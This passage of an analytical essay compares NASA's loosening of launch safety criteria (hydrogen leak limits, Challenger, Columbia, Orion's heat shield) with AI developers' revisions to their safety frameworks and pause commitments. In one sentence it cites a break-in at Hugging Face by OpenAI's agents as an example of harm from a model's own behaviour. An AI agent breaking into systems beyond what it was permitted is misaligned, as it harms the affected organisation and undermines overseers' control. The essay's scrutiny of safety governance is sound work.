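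On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the delay. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, or how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 people from model development to safety and security work.

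Anthropic was delaying training, so it had no finished model that could pass or fail a release test. It is also unclear how much the delay cost the company. Investors did not treat it as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading 11 days earlier, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The delay also followed public criticism of the company by safety researchers, though Amodei may well have acted for the reasons he gave.

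### Why most recorded AI delays are not about danger

These cases are prominent because companies announced them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from GovAI, which studies AI policy, provides a more systematic count. It examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026 to find models that reached the EU or UK later than the United States, or never.

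One study found that 11% of model releases were delayed or did not happen in the EU, and 7% in the UK, for a total of 68 instances. Judging by those percentages, the total appears to count a model twice if it was late in both markets.

| Main cause | Instances | Share of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation, mostly data protection | 56 | 82% |
| Computing limits, language support, product readiness and similar reasons | 9 | 13% |
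| Neither of the above | 3 | 4% |

The researchers inferred the causes from public sources and call the regulatory figure tentative. Such a delay may have little to do with danger. For example, Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, reached Anthropic's EU web app 71 days late, although European developers could build on it from the first day.

The dataset can't show how often companies delay models for safety. It compares Europe with the United States, so a model that is late everywhere, like OpenAI's open-weight model, does not count as late. The dataset does give good reason not to treat every missing or late model as evidence of caution. In 2026 the researchers found no publicly released models that arrived late in Europe, but they found several, including Mythos, that companies gave only to selected users. Anthropic later withdrew Mythos because of US export controls, which were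 a government's decision rather than a company's.

### How much a delay proves

A delay is good evidence that a criterion is strong if the organisation wrote the criterion down beforehand, failed to meet it and had something to lose by waiting. The 29 August scrub meets all three conditions. OpenAI clearly had something to lose by delaying GPT-6.1 Astra, and that delay would meet the other two conditions if OpenAI had set its bar before seeing the results.

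A delay shows only that the organisation valued meeting the criterion more than avoiding that particular delay. When NASA called off the 29 August launch, its next opportunity was a few days away, so the decision is weaker evidence of what NASA would do if the next opportunity were a year away or a rival were about to launch first.

Counting delays also gives a biased picture. If an organisation misses ten criteria in a year, delays for two and quietly ignores the other eight, the public sees only the two careful decisions. To find the other eight, investigators would need the test results from launches and releases that went ahead on time.

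Anthropic will soon have to decide whether to extend its six-week delay. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reported that Amodei said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". An extension would be stronger evidence of caution than the first six weeks because it would hold the release back further. But "satisfied" is not a measurable limit, so an outsider would still need to know what progress Anthropic had required and whether it had set that requirement before January.

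## Changing the limit: hydrogen leaks and AI safety thresholds

In 2022, the launch team had to stop fuelling the Space Launch System when hydrogen made up more than 4% of the gas around its fuel connections. By the first Artemis II rehearsal, in February 2026, NASA had raised the limit to 16%. The connections leaked in both years, and the second rocket was going to carry a crew. NASA based the new limit on ignition tests, so the change may be a justified revision rather than an erosion of safety standards. AI companies have also rewritten parts of their safety frameworks since 2023, but more in response to rivals than to test results.

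### Where the hydrogen collects

Hydrogen reaches the core stage through a tail service mast, a structure about three storeys tall beside the base of the rocket. A plate on the mast presses against a matching plate on the rocket, and two hydrogen lines cross the joint. An 8-inch (20 cm) line fills and drains the tank, and a 4-inch (10 cm) line carries off the hydrogen that chills the engines. Both have quick disconnects, fittings that must seal tightly during fuelling and separate at liftoff.

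The seals are made of Teflon. At liquid hydrogen's temperature of -253°C, Teflon stays somewhat pliable while metals often turn brittle, as Aerospace America explained. Hydrogen molecules are small enough to escape through tiny gaps, and the cold can weaken the seals, according to National Geographic's *Why it's so hard to fuel the Artemis rockets*.

The escaped hydrogen collects in a cavity between the two plates. The launch team flushes the cavity with an inert gas to keep air out, and a tube carries samples to a mass spectrometer, which measures how much hydrogen they contain. Sloss reported in 2022 that the inert gas was helium, while Spaceflight Now's *Moon mission fueling test concludes with no major problems* (2026) referred to nitrogen.

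Hydrogen cannot burn without oxygen, so the danger comes from air getting in or hydrogen getting out. Honeycutt, the Artemis II mission manager, said the result could be "just a small flame that can't sustain itself, or something much worse", according to Aerospace America.

### From 4% to 16%

Hydrogen can burn in ordinary air at concentrations between about 4% and 75%. NASA used the bottom of that range as its limit. Tom Clark, the launch team's lead engineer for the core stage's propellant tanks, called this "a very, very conservative number" in an interview with NASASpaceflight (2022). He said hydrogen ignites at 4% only in nearly perfect laboratory conditions, and that the inert gas in the cavity gave further protection.

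*NASA teams take SLS through fueling test to inform launch date* (Gebhardt, 2022) reports that the detectors registered 8% on 3 September 2022. After calling off the launch, engineers took the joint apart and found a dent of about a hundredth of an inch in the seal of the wider line. They replaced the seal, but the new one leaked at the same point in the fuelling test on 21 September, when the reading reached about 7%, so the dent was probably not the main cause.

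The team stopped the flow, let the fitting warm up and started again more gently. The reading then stayed below 1% until the tank was nearly full. NASA had developed this procedure in ground tests years earlier, after engineers noticed that leaks often shrank once a seal had warmed.

For the September test, engineers were also prepared to let the hydrogen concentration rise to 10% for up to five minutes to see whether a leak would settle by itself. Later that day, a leak in the narrower line reached 5% and then diminished while the test continued, according to SpaceNews' *SLS tanking test*. NASA considered using the same short-term allowance for the November launch.

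After Artemis I, launch staff used data from the flight to review the launch commit criteria, as NASASpaceflight's *EGS launch team applying first SLS launch lessons to future Artemis missions* (2023) reported. Launch director Blackwell-Thompson later said NASA had set the 16% limit after that mission, according to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch*.

| When | Hydrogen allowed in the cavity | Basis |
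|---|---|---|
| Rehearsals and first two launch attempts, 2022 | 4% | Lowest concentration that can burn in air |
| Fuelling test, 21 September 2022 | Up to 10% for five minutes | A trial to see whether leaks would settle |
| First Artemis II rehearsal, 2 February 2026 | 16% | Ignition tests |

During the February 2026 rehearsal, the hydrogen concentration rose from 12% to 16% after the team switched from slow to fast filling (Bergin, *Artemis II*, 2026). The team stopped loading hydrogen twice because the leak exceeded the limit (NASA, *Artemis II Wet Dress Rehearsal*, 2026). They eventually filled the tanks by varying the flow and temperature.

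When the team pressurised the hydrogen tank for the final countdown, the concentration rose again very quickly and the count stopped. Blackwell-Thompson said afterwards that "we had something there we didn't understand". The new limit therefore stopped a test that NASA needed to complete, and the agency lost its February launch dates as a result.

Under the old limit, the team would have had to stop sooner and might not have filled the tanks that day. The crew's launch on 1 April does not seem to have depended on the looser limit, because the team saw no significant leaks then.

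### What the ignition tests can support

Clark said in 2022 that engineers had come across tests from 2011 in a setup that imitated the space between the plates. He believed the tests showed that hydrogen there became flammable only at about 16%. In 2026, Blackwell-Thompson described tests in which an outside agency added hydrogen to find out when it would ignite, "and at 16% you could not". The two officials may have been describing the same tests.

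If so, the evidence was 11 years older than the leaks that made it useful, so nobody could have designed the tests to keep a launch on schedule. The results could also have been unfavorable to NASA, since the hydrogen might have ignited at 6%. But NASA kept the 4% limit until leaks began preventing launches, which is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

The two accounts imply different safety margins. On Clark's account, the new limit is about the concentration at which the gas becomes flammable, and the old limit was a quarter of that. On Blackwell-Thompson's account, ignition starts somewhere above 16%, and the margin depends on how far above.

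A margin matters because leaks can grow quickly. Suppose the concentration rises by one percentage point per second and the team needs five seconds to stop the flow. With a 4% limit, the concentration peaks at 9%. With a 16% limit, it peaks at 21%, which is higher than either official's figure.

The number of times the testers tried to ignite the gas also matters. If they tried 10 times at a 16% concentration and failed each time, the chance of ignition on each attempt could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, it would be no more than about 1%.

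The limit probably depends on the inert gas as well. If the cavity held 16% hydrogen and the rest air, it would contain about 17.6% oxygen, and hydrogen needs only about 5% oxygen to burn. Keeping the oxygen below that level would take at least 60% inert gas. The testers presumably had inert gas in their cavity too, since 16% hydrogen burns readily in air. If so, the limit is safe only while the flushing works.

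NASA's public explanations left out the name of the outside agency, the number of attempts and the gas mixture. They also left out who approved the new limit and whether any of them were independent of the launch schedule. The test result supports a limit higher than 4%, but outsiders cannot tell whether it supports 16% rather than, say, 10%.

### A measured limit or an uncured leak

NASA's defenders can argue that the agency replaced an inherited limit with one based on measurements. The 4% figure is for hydrogen in open air, but the gas was in a flushed cavity. Unnecessary stops also do harm, because each fuelling wears the tanks and each new attempt brings its own risks.

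NASA also tried to fix some of the leaks. After Artemis I, engineers redesigned a valve and a flexible hose that had leaked, and replaced some mounting hardware with welds. Blackwell-Thompson said the redesigned valve and hose did not leak in February 2026.

On the critical reading, NASA had three years between the flights to fix the leaks. *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks* (Dinner, 2026) pointed out that the 2026 leak appeared in the same connection as the 2022 leak. NASA had known about this type of problem since at least 1990, when hydrogen leaks grounded the Space Shuttle fleet for months in what veterans still call "the summer of hydrogen". The supplier had been testing the seals with liquid nitrogen, which is warmer than liquid hydrogen and has larger molecules.

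Early in the new rocket's development, a NASA team had also studied how to avoid leaks like those from a hydrogen vent connection that had delayed three shuttle missions, according to *Shuttle Scrubber* (Bergin, 2012).

By November 2022, Clark said, the team had replaced the seals a couple of times and was focusing more on gentler ways of loading the fuel. Better procedures and a higher limit made it easier to put off redesigning the connection. No public evidence shows that managers raised the limit to delay a redesign.

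NASA still did not understand the leak in 2026. Honeycutt said that ground tests could reproduce only some of the conditions on the pad. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, suspected that vibration on the way to the pad had contributed. Officials later blamed moisture in the Teflon seals, according to Design Development Today's *Amid Ongoing Delays, NASA Announces Big Structural Changes to Lunar Program* (2026). Jacob Leachman, who directs a hydrogen research centre at Washington State University, told Aerospace America that the United States had underinvested in liquid hydrogen research and training for decades.

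Engineers can measure when leaked gas will ignite without knowing why the seal leaks. But if they do not know the cause, they cannot predict as reliably how fast the leak might grow, which makes a thin margin harder to defend.

After technicians replaced the seals, Isaacman reported "materially lower leak rates", according to KWBU (2026). He also promised to redesign the connections before Artemis III, Newsday reported. By 20 November 2026, NASA was testing a fitting with two seals, according to Aerospace America's *NASA tests redesigned SLS fitting meant to prevent hydrogen leaks* (2026). Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reported that the agency also planned a fuelling test around the end of the year, before a launch in mid-2027.

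The new fitting comes more than four years after the first leaks at the pad. That delay supports the critics' view of how NASA handled the leak, but it does not make the higher limit unsafe. The limit looks like a justified revision with poor public documentation. The slow redesign, which led NASA to miss launch dates, seems to reflect weak engineering management. It may also partly reflect normalisation of deviance, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for coming to accept a known anomaly because it has not yet caused a disaster.

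### OpenAI's clause about rivals

AI companies have changed their frameworks several times, and some of the changes were plainly loosenings.

| Company and date | Earlier text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless AI development by a rogue state | Might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
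| OpenAI, April 2025 | No provision about rivals | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protections against theft had to cover the company's own employees | Excluded employees with access to systems that handle model weights |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models | Does not promise to pause alone |

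OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, said the company would not release a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards. The current version, from April 2025, replaced that rule with a judgement about whether the safeguards are sufficient, and added the clause about rivals.

The clause applies if another developer releases a system with a High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms what that developer has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and stays more protective than that developer.

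OpenAI argues that when a rival releases a model without safeguards, the risk to the world rises and OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce it. Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI to attack hospital computers, and 900 of them can already get the help they need from the rival's model. If OpenAI then released an equally capable model without safeguards, it would help at most 100 more people, whereas it could have helped all 1,000 if OpenAI had released it first.

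This is a reasonable way to estimate the effect of one release. But the danger to hospitals has grown, because at least 900 attackers now have help. The clause lets OpenAI respond to a more dangerous world by weakening its protections, on the grounds that they no longer achieve as much.

It also ties OpenAI's standards partly to those of a less careful company. If OpenAI's model refused 95% of dangerous requests and the rival's refused 60%, OpenAI's would still be more protective at 61%. The condition about overall risk might rule out such a large drop, but OpenAI itself decides whether that condition is met.

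OpenAI wrote this clause before it needed to use it, as NASA did with the "unless" in its lightning rule. NASA's exception depends on measured distances and electric fields, while OpenAI's depends on a judgement about risk. The clause does not apply when a rival is merely about to release a better model.

OpenAI relied on its own tests and safeguards in its public case for releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The clause is therefore better evidence of how a criterion could loosen than of a criterion that has loosened.

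### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, it would pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up. The promise was unusually strong, and it did not depend on other developers doing the same.

The first notable loosening close to a release came in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to apply ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards, to Claude Opus 4. About a week before the release, the company narrowed the ASL-3 rules on theft. The safeguards no longer had to stop theft by employees who already had, or could request, access to systems that handle the model's weights.

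Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that Anthropic had weakened its requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic had some grounds for the change, because stopping a skilled insider is much harder than stopping an ordinary criminal, and a company might reasonably leave protection against insiders for a later level. But it published no measurement showing that insiders had become less of a threat. The timing makes this the closest AI parallel to changing a launch limit in the last week before liftoff.

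In the same month, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Its staff had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological weapons, but they could not rule it out.

The larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy dropped the promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the world could become less safe. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," Anthropic wrote in the policy, and a company that had paused would lose some of its ability to do frontier safety research.

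In *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (TIME, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" and that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

Anthropic's second reason concerned the thresholds themselves. The company had hoped that tests would show clearly whether a model had crossed one. Instead, its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so staff could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that the company had a more powerful model before the results arrived. Anthropic added that no single company could meet some of the security standards for the highest levels without government help.

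Anthropic now relies on its safety goals and Risk Reports instead of the promise, and outside experts review some of the reports. TIME reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The first condition depends on competitors, so Anthropic might not delay development of a very dangerous model if it were in second place.

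Google DeepMind qualified its commitments in a similar way at least a year before Anthropic dropped its promise. The *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them, and the 2026 version still takes rivals' models into account. Google DeepMind attracted less criticism than Anthropic, probably because it had never promised as much.

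### The case against Anthropic's change

Chris Painter, policy director of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told TIME that the change showed safety methods were not keeping up with AI capabilities. He praised the emphasis on transparency but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Regular reports inform people about risk but don't necessarily force them to stop and decide, as even an imprecise written threshold can.

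The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, organised a much harsher statement in November 2026. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and criticised the company for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

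Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86* (2026).

The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, so they probably had different reasons for signing. Their number is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic's models are. The statement's point about consistency is stronger, because Anthropic made a promise for the case in which safety and competition conflicted, then withdrew it when competition had become intense.

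Anthropic can reply that its 2023 promise assumed governments and rivals would follow, and that they did not follow far enough. This is a fair reason to reconsider a strategy, but it also means outsiders should put less trust in the company's other promises, which may rest on assumptions that could also fail. The six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November shows that the company can still wait, but the current policy largely leaves that decision to the company.

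### A smaller hazard or a faster rival

NASA and the AI companies had different kinds of reasons for loosening a criterion. The ignition tests were evidence about the hazard, because they measured when the gas in the cavity would burn. If China had been about to land astronauts on the Moon, NASA might have been more eager to launch, but the hydrogen would have ignited just as easily.

The AI case is less simple because the harm from misuse depends partly on what else is available. An attacker who cannot get help from one model can switch to another, so a rival's release can be evidence that a company's safeguards prevent less harm than they used to. But a rival's fast progress is not evidence of this before the rival releases. If a competitor will have an equally capable model in three months, releasing now still gives attackers three extra months.

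The argument from rivals is also much weaker for harm that a model causes through its own behaviour, because each poorly controlled model adds a separate danger. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would have been no less harmful if another company's agents had already broken into a different firm.

Anthropic made a different argument about pausing in February 2026, saying that stopping alone could make the overall outcome worse by leaving the lead to less careful developers. It did not say that its models had become safer or that its own releases mattered less. The argument may be true, but it depends on how careful those developers are, how much of its lead Anthropic would lose by pausing and what it would do with the extra time. Anthropic cannot test these things as directly as NASA could test a mixture of gases, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

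Unclear thresholds are a better reason for revision, but they do not by themselves justify removing the obligation to stop. NASA's 4% limit was poorly suited to the place where the team applied it, but NASA replaced it with another number that could stop a countdown. An AI company with a vague threshold could likewise write a more precise one, or treat an unclear result as a sign that the model has crossed it, as Anthropic did in May 2025.

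| Change | Fixed in advance | What changed | Evidence that the hazard was smaller | Independent approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's hydrogen limit | Yes, 4% | Raised to 16% | Ignition tests, with few details public | Unclear |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals | Yes, required safeguards | Added an exception | None; the argument concerns OpenAI's share of the risk | Nobody outside the company |
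| Anthropic's rule on insiders | Yes, ASL-3 security | Narrowed about a week before a release | None published | Board of directors |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Yes, though the thresholds were vague | Removed | None; the reasons concern rivals and unclear tests | Board of directors |
| Google DeepMind's condition about the field | Yes, recommended safeguards | Made partly conditional on others | None; the argument concerns the effect of acting alone | Nobody outside the company |

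Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is a stronger check than the chief executive's approval alone, but the board is also responsible for the company's commercial success, so it is not fully independent of the release schedule.

Judged by these questions, the change to the hydrogen limit comes closest to a justified revision. The change to the insider rule looks most like erosion under a deadline, though its timing is circumstantial evidence and Anthropic may have had it in mind for months. Removing the promise to pause is also erosion if competition counts as time or money pressure. A company can erode a criterion and still be right that keeping it would have been worse, but it has to defend that decision as a strategy rather than as a finding about safety.

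Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. This makes it harder to loosen a written rule quietly. But the justification doesn't have to include evidence that the hazard has shrunk, so a company can comply by explaining that its rivals have moved ahead.

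## Going ahead with a known defect

If a part keeps showing the same fault and every flight still ends safely, engineers and managers may come to treat the fault as normal, and so loosen a limit without rewriting it. NASA lost two space shuttles this way. Critics feared it might lose another crew in April 2026, when four astronauts flew around the Moon in an Orion capsule whose heat shield had a known flaw.

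### The damaged seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Its two boosters consisted of stacked segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The designers had intended that hot gas from the burning fuel would never damage the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, gas eroded one of them.

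In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to accept the damage. Engineers examined the ring, ran tests and thought they understood the problem. A few flights went well, and then the erosion returned. Because the shuttle kept coming back after each fix, NASA began to view the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA waived its requirements for the rings instead of grounding the shuttle to redesign the joint. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan says that engineers were working on the joint but "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

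Some officials counted partial damage as proof of a safety margin. When gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, they said the joint had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint.

Forecasters expected freezing weather for Challenger's launch. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which the O-ring seals had flown. NASA's managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it after a private discussion. Thiokol engineers later testified that they had to prove the booster was unsafe, although a contractor normally had to show that its booster was safe to fly.

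They could not do so with the charts they had. Gas had leaked past a ring on the coldest flight, but it had also done so on one of the warmest. The commission later included the flights without damage and found a clear pattern:

| Temperature of the joints | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, there was about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones. The engineers' warning was right, and NASA already had the data to support it.

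Vaughan rejects the usual story that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. According to a summary by Psych Safety, she found that nobody had broken a rule or taken a risk they understood to be deadly. They were following the norms of an organisation that had grown used to the damage. But the schedule still matters in her explanation. In ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018), she describes a belief in acceptable risk that formed among people working on the problem, "pushed forward by the culture of production" higher up.

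If Vaughan is right, investigators may find no memo ordering anyone to ignore a hazard to meet a launch date. Schedule pressure may have had its effect years earlier, when managers decided to keep flying while engineers worked on a fix. Her account is less convincing for the last evening, when Thiokol's managers reversed a specific recommendation within hours after their customer objected.

### Foam strikes and a date for the space station

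Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. During its launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and broken a hole in the edge of the left wing. The tank was not supposed to shed anything that could damage the shuttle, but foam had come off on most of the flights for which NASA had usable pictures.

Vaughan's chapter *System Effects* explains why few people were alarmed. NASA treated the shuttle as a routine vehicle even though it was still experimental, and something unexpected happened to many of its parts on every mission. Among so many anomalies, foam strikes and eroded O-rings did not stand out as danger signals.

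A large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002. Managers allowed the next two launches, the second of which was Columbia's, to go ahead before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

The board that investigated the accident found that the schedule had played a part. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board thought this pressure had probably begun to affect managers' decisions, including their response to the October strike. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for photographs of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The board noted that engineers again had to prove there was a danger, when managers should have asked for proof that the shuttle was safe.

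Flying with a known fault is not always normalisation of deviance. Every complicated vehicle has faults, and engineers can have good reasons for accepting one. But they need to know its cause and have evidence beyond the fact that earlier flights survived.

### What came back from the Moon in 2022

Orion's heat shield is about 16.5 feet (5 metres) across and consists of almost 200 blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away evenly as it heats up. NASA also used Avcoat on the Apollo capsules, but in a honeycomb with more than 360,000 cells.

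Orion's 2014 test flight used the honeycomb too, but NASA then switched to blocks. The honeycomb had cracked at its seams during manufacture and was slow to make, and former deputy administrator Pam Melroy said the change was "really all about producibility", according to Wattles in *The Artemis II astronauts are heading home*.

In December 2022, Orion returned from the uncrewed Artemis I flight at nearly 25,000 mph (40,000 km/h), with temperatures around the capsule of about 5,000°F (2,760°C). *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2024) reported that engineers later found more than 100 places where charred Avcoat had cracked and broken off the heat shield in fragments.

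The cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe. But the auditors pointed out that the same fault could kill the crew of a later flight, because the shield might fail to keep the heat out or the fragments might damage the capsule enough to make a parachute fail.

They also reported that three of the four bolts between the capsule and its service module had melted more than expected. Using corrected figures, engineers predicted more melting than Orion's design allowed. Melting beyond that limit could let hot gas get behind the heat shield and break up the capsule. For Artemis II, NASA made small changes to the bolts, packed more insulation into the gaps around them, and left a full redesign for later flights.

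In March 2023, before engineers knew what had damaged Orion's heat shield, the programme manager, Howard Hu, told reporters that there was "a significant amount of margin" left. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, quotes this remark and objects that nobody can claim a margin without understanding how the shield fails. Feynman had made much the same objection to the safety factor of three.

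The comparison with the shuttle is limited, though, because NASA did not keep flying Orion while it looked for the cause. In January 2024 it delayed Artemis II from November 2024 to September 2025, and that December it delayed the flight again, to April 2026. Faults in Orion's circuitry and batteries contributed to the delays along with the shield, so not all of the extra time is evidence of caution about the shield.

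### Gas trapped inside the shield

NASA announced the cause in December 2024. On its return, Orion had used a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the atmosphere, rises again on its own lift, and then makes its final descent. This allows a wider choice of landing sites.

The first dip into the atmosphere heated the shield. The heating eased when the capsule rose, but the heat left in the Avcoat kept producing gas. Most of the material was not permeable enough to let the gas out, so pressure built up until the outer layer cracked and pieces broke away.

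Engineers had tested the material for a skip entry before the flight, but at much higher heating rates, which made the test less likely to reveal this fault. The stronger heat quickly turned the surface into porous char, which let the gas escape. The milder heat of the flight still produced gas but formed char more slowly.

NASA had several kinds of evidence for its explanation. Engineers cut about 200 samples from the shield and ran 121 heating tests. They reproduced the cracking in an upgraded arc jet, a machine that blasts material with very hot gas. About 6% of the shield's surface happened to be permeable, and those areas had not cracked.

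This is a much stronger case than the early one for accepting the O-rings. The trapped-gas explanation accounted for both the damaged and undamaged places, and the laboratory tests could have shown it to be wrong.

Camarda, however, says NASA had seen the problem before. In a review report, he found a picture of Avcoat cracking and losing pieces during a 2019 arc jet test. When he raised it at a meeting, he says, officials called it easy to overlook, and NASA's associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, replied that "hindsight is 20/20". If Camarda's account is right, engineers treated a warning as an oddity three years before Artemis I flew, a small example of the habit Vaughan described.

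### Why NASA kept the shield

By the time Artemis I flew, technicians had already installed the heat shield on the Artemis II capsule. NASA had made it even less permeable than the first one, before it knew that permeability mattered. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut on the independent review team, told Wattles that the new shield had no permeable areas.

NASA decided to keep the shield and change the flight path. Orion would come down more steeply, with a much smaller rise after the first dip, so the shield would face greater stress for a shorter time. Future shields would use a more permeable form of Avcoat.

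NASA could have taken a more cautious option by replacing the shield or by flying the new path without a crew first, for the same reasons that had favoured an empty capsule in 2017. Scientific American's *40 years after Challenger disaster, NASA faces safety fears on Artemis II* (2026) reports that officials said a redesign would take too long and judged another re-entry test too expensive. Melroy, who oversaw the heat shield investigation, told Wattles that managers "sometimes have to make these trades for cost, schedule and performance".

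Her remark is unusually direct evidence that the schedule influenced a decision about a crew's safety. NASA also had a technical reason, because a new manufacturing process would bring its own uncertainties. But it planned to use that process for later flights, so time and cost probably mattered more.

Before NASA announced its decision, the inspector general warned that a new flight path could make the cracking worse or cause a different failure. The inspector general also told NASA to make sure it understood the root cause before launch, and NASA agreed. Kshatriya set a similar condition in 2024, when SpaceNews quoted him as saying that "we either will have flight rationale or we won't". Flight rationale is NASA's term for the argument that a vehicle is safe enough to fly with a particular problem.

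That rightly puts the burden of proof on the people who want to fly. NASA delayed the launch while engineers looked for the cause, but then treated the schedule as a reason not to replace the shield. It no longer required Avcoat to wear away evenly, as it had originally expected, before it would launch. Olivas said of the shield, "Yes, it's going to crack," but he supported the flight.

### The reviewers and the dissenters

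Paul Hill, a former shuttle flight director, led the independent review of NASA's investigation in 2024. He expected to reject the engineers' case, telling Stahl (2026) in *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*, "I was expecting to wire-brush them." After three months, his team agreed with NASA about the cause.

Hill's change of mind deserves some weight because he started out sceptical. But his team reviewed NASA's evidence without producing its own. Camarda says the team had no money for separate tests or analysis, and that its leader told members early on that the report would include no dissenting opinions. NASA redacted most of the report before releasing it, so outsiders cannot check how the team dealt with objections.

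Camarda's strongest technical argument is that 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces came off during the first period of heating, which lasted about four minutes. If so, heat trapped during the later skip could not have caused those losses, and removing most of the skip might not prevent them.

He concluded that the new path would "do little" to stop pieces breaking off, but his figures don't fully support that. They imply that 55 to 60% of the pieces came off later, when a smaller skip could have helped. The steeper descent would also change the first period of heating. Still, the pieces lost in those first minutes show that NASA's public explanation was incomplete.

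Another dispute was about the Crack Indication Tool, a computer model that NASA used to predict when the shield would start to crack. Camarda argued that it relied on small, flat samples and could not predict how cracks would grow. Olivas accepted that it could not predict growth but trusted it for a narrower purpose, because its predictions had matched laboratory tests and it could recreate the conditions that cracked the first shield.

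Even those who supported flying acknowledged that something unexpected could happen. Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who had advised the investigation, called the flight "a moderate risk". He took some comfort from the composite structure beneath the Avcoat, which had briefly survived re-entry temperatures in tests, though NASA had not designed it as a backup. The structure may have provided real protection, but engineers who start counting on unplanned protection are reasoning much like those who were reassured by the second O-ring.

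Dan Rasky, a heat shield expert who had worked at NASA for more than 30 years, thought astronauts should not fly. He told Wattles that once large pieces come off the heat shield, the vehicle is close to failing even if it survives, like someone at the edge of a cliff in fog. In Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*, Ed Pope, an engineer who makes heat shield materials, put the chance of failure between 1 in 5 and 1 in 50. He gave no calculation, so his range is best read as an expert's guess.

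On 8 January 2026, NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, held a meeting with supporters and critics of the flight. Olivas arrived with serious doubts and left satisfied. According to Camarda, Isaacman opened by declaring the decision final, and Camarda could not present his case. Isaacman said the meeting was meant to gauge dissenting opinions and had "only reaffirmed" his confidence.

Stahl wrote that two concerned former astronauts appeared to accept the decision afterwards. Camarda plainly did not, since he later published a long criticism of it. If he is right about how the meeting began, it was a poor test of the decision, because an official who has already announced a conclusion needs a very strong argument to abandon it. The critics would effectively have had to prove that the flight was unsafe.

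### A readiness review without a risk figure

NASA's managers approved the flight at the readiness review in March 2026. The crew joined by video link to hear how the managers had assessed the heat shield. *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*, by CNN's Wattles, reported that the chairs paused to let anyone dissent, and nobody did. "I think we've all agreed that we've got a good heat shield," said Lori Glaze, the senior official in charge of the programme.

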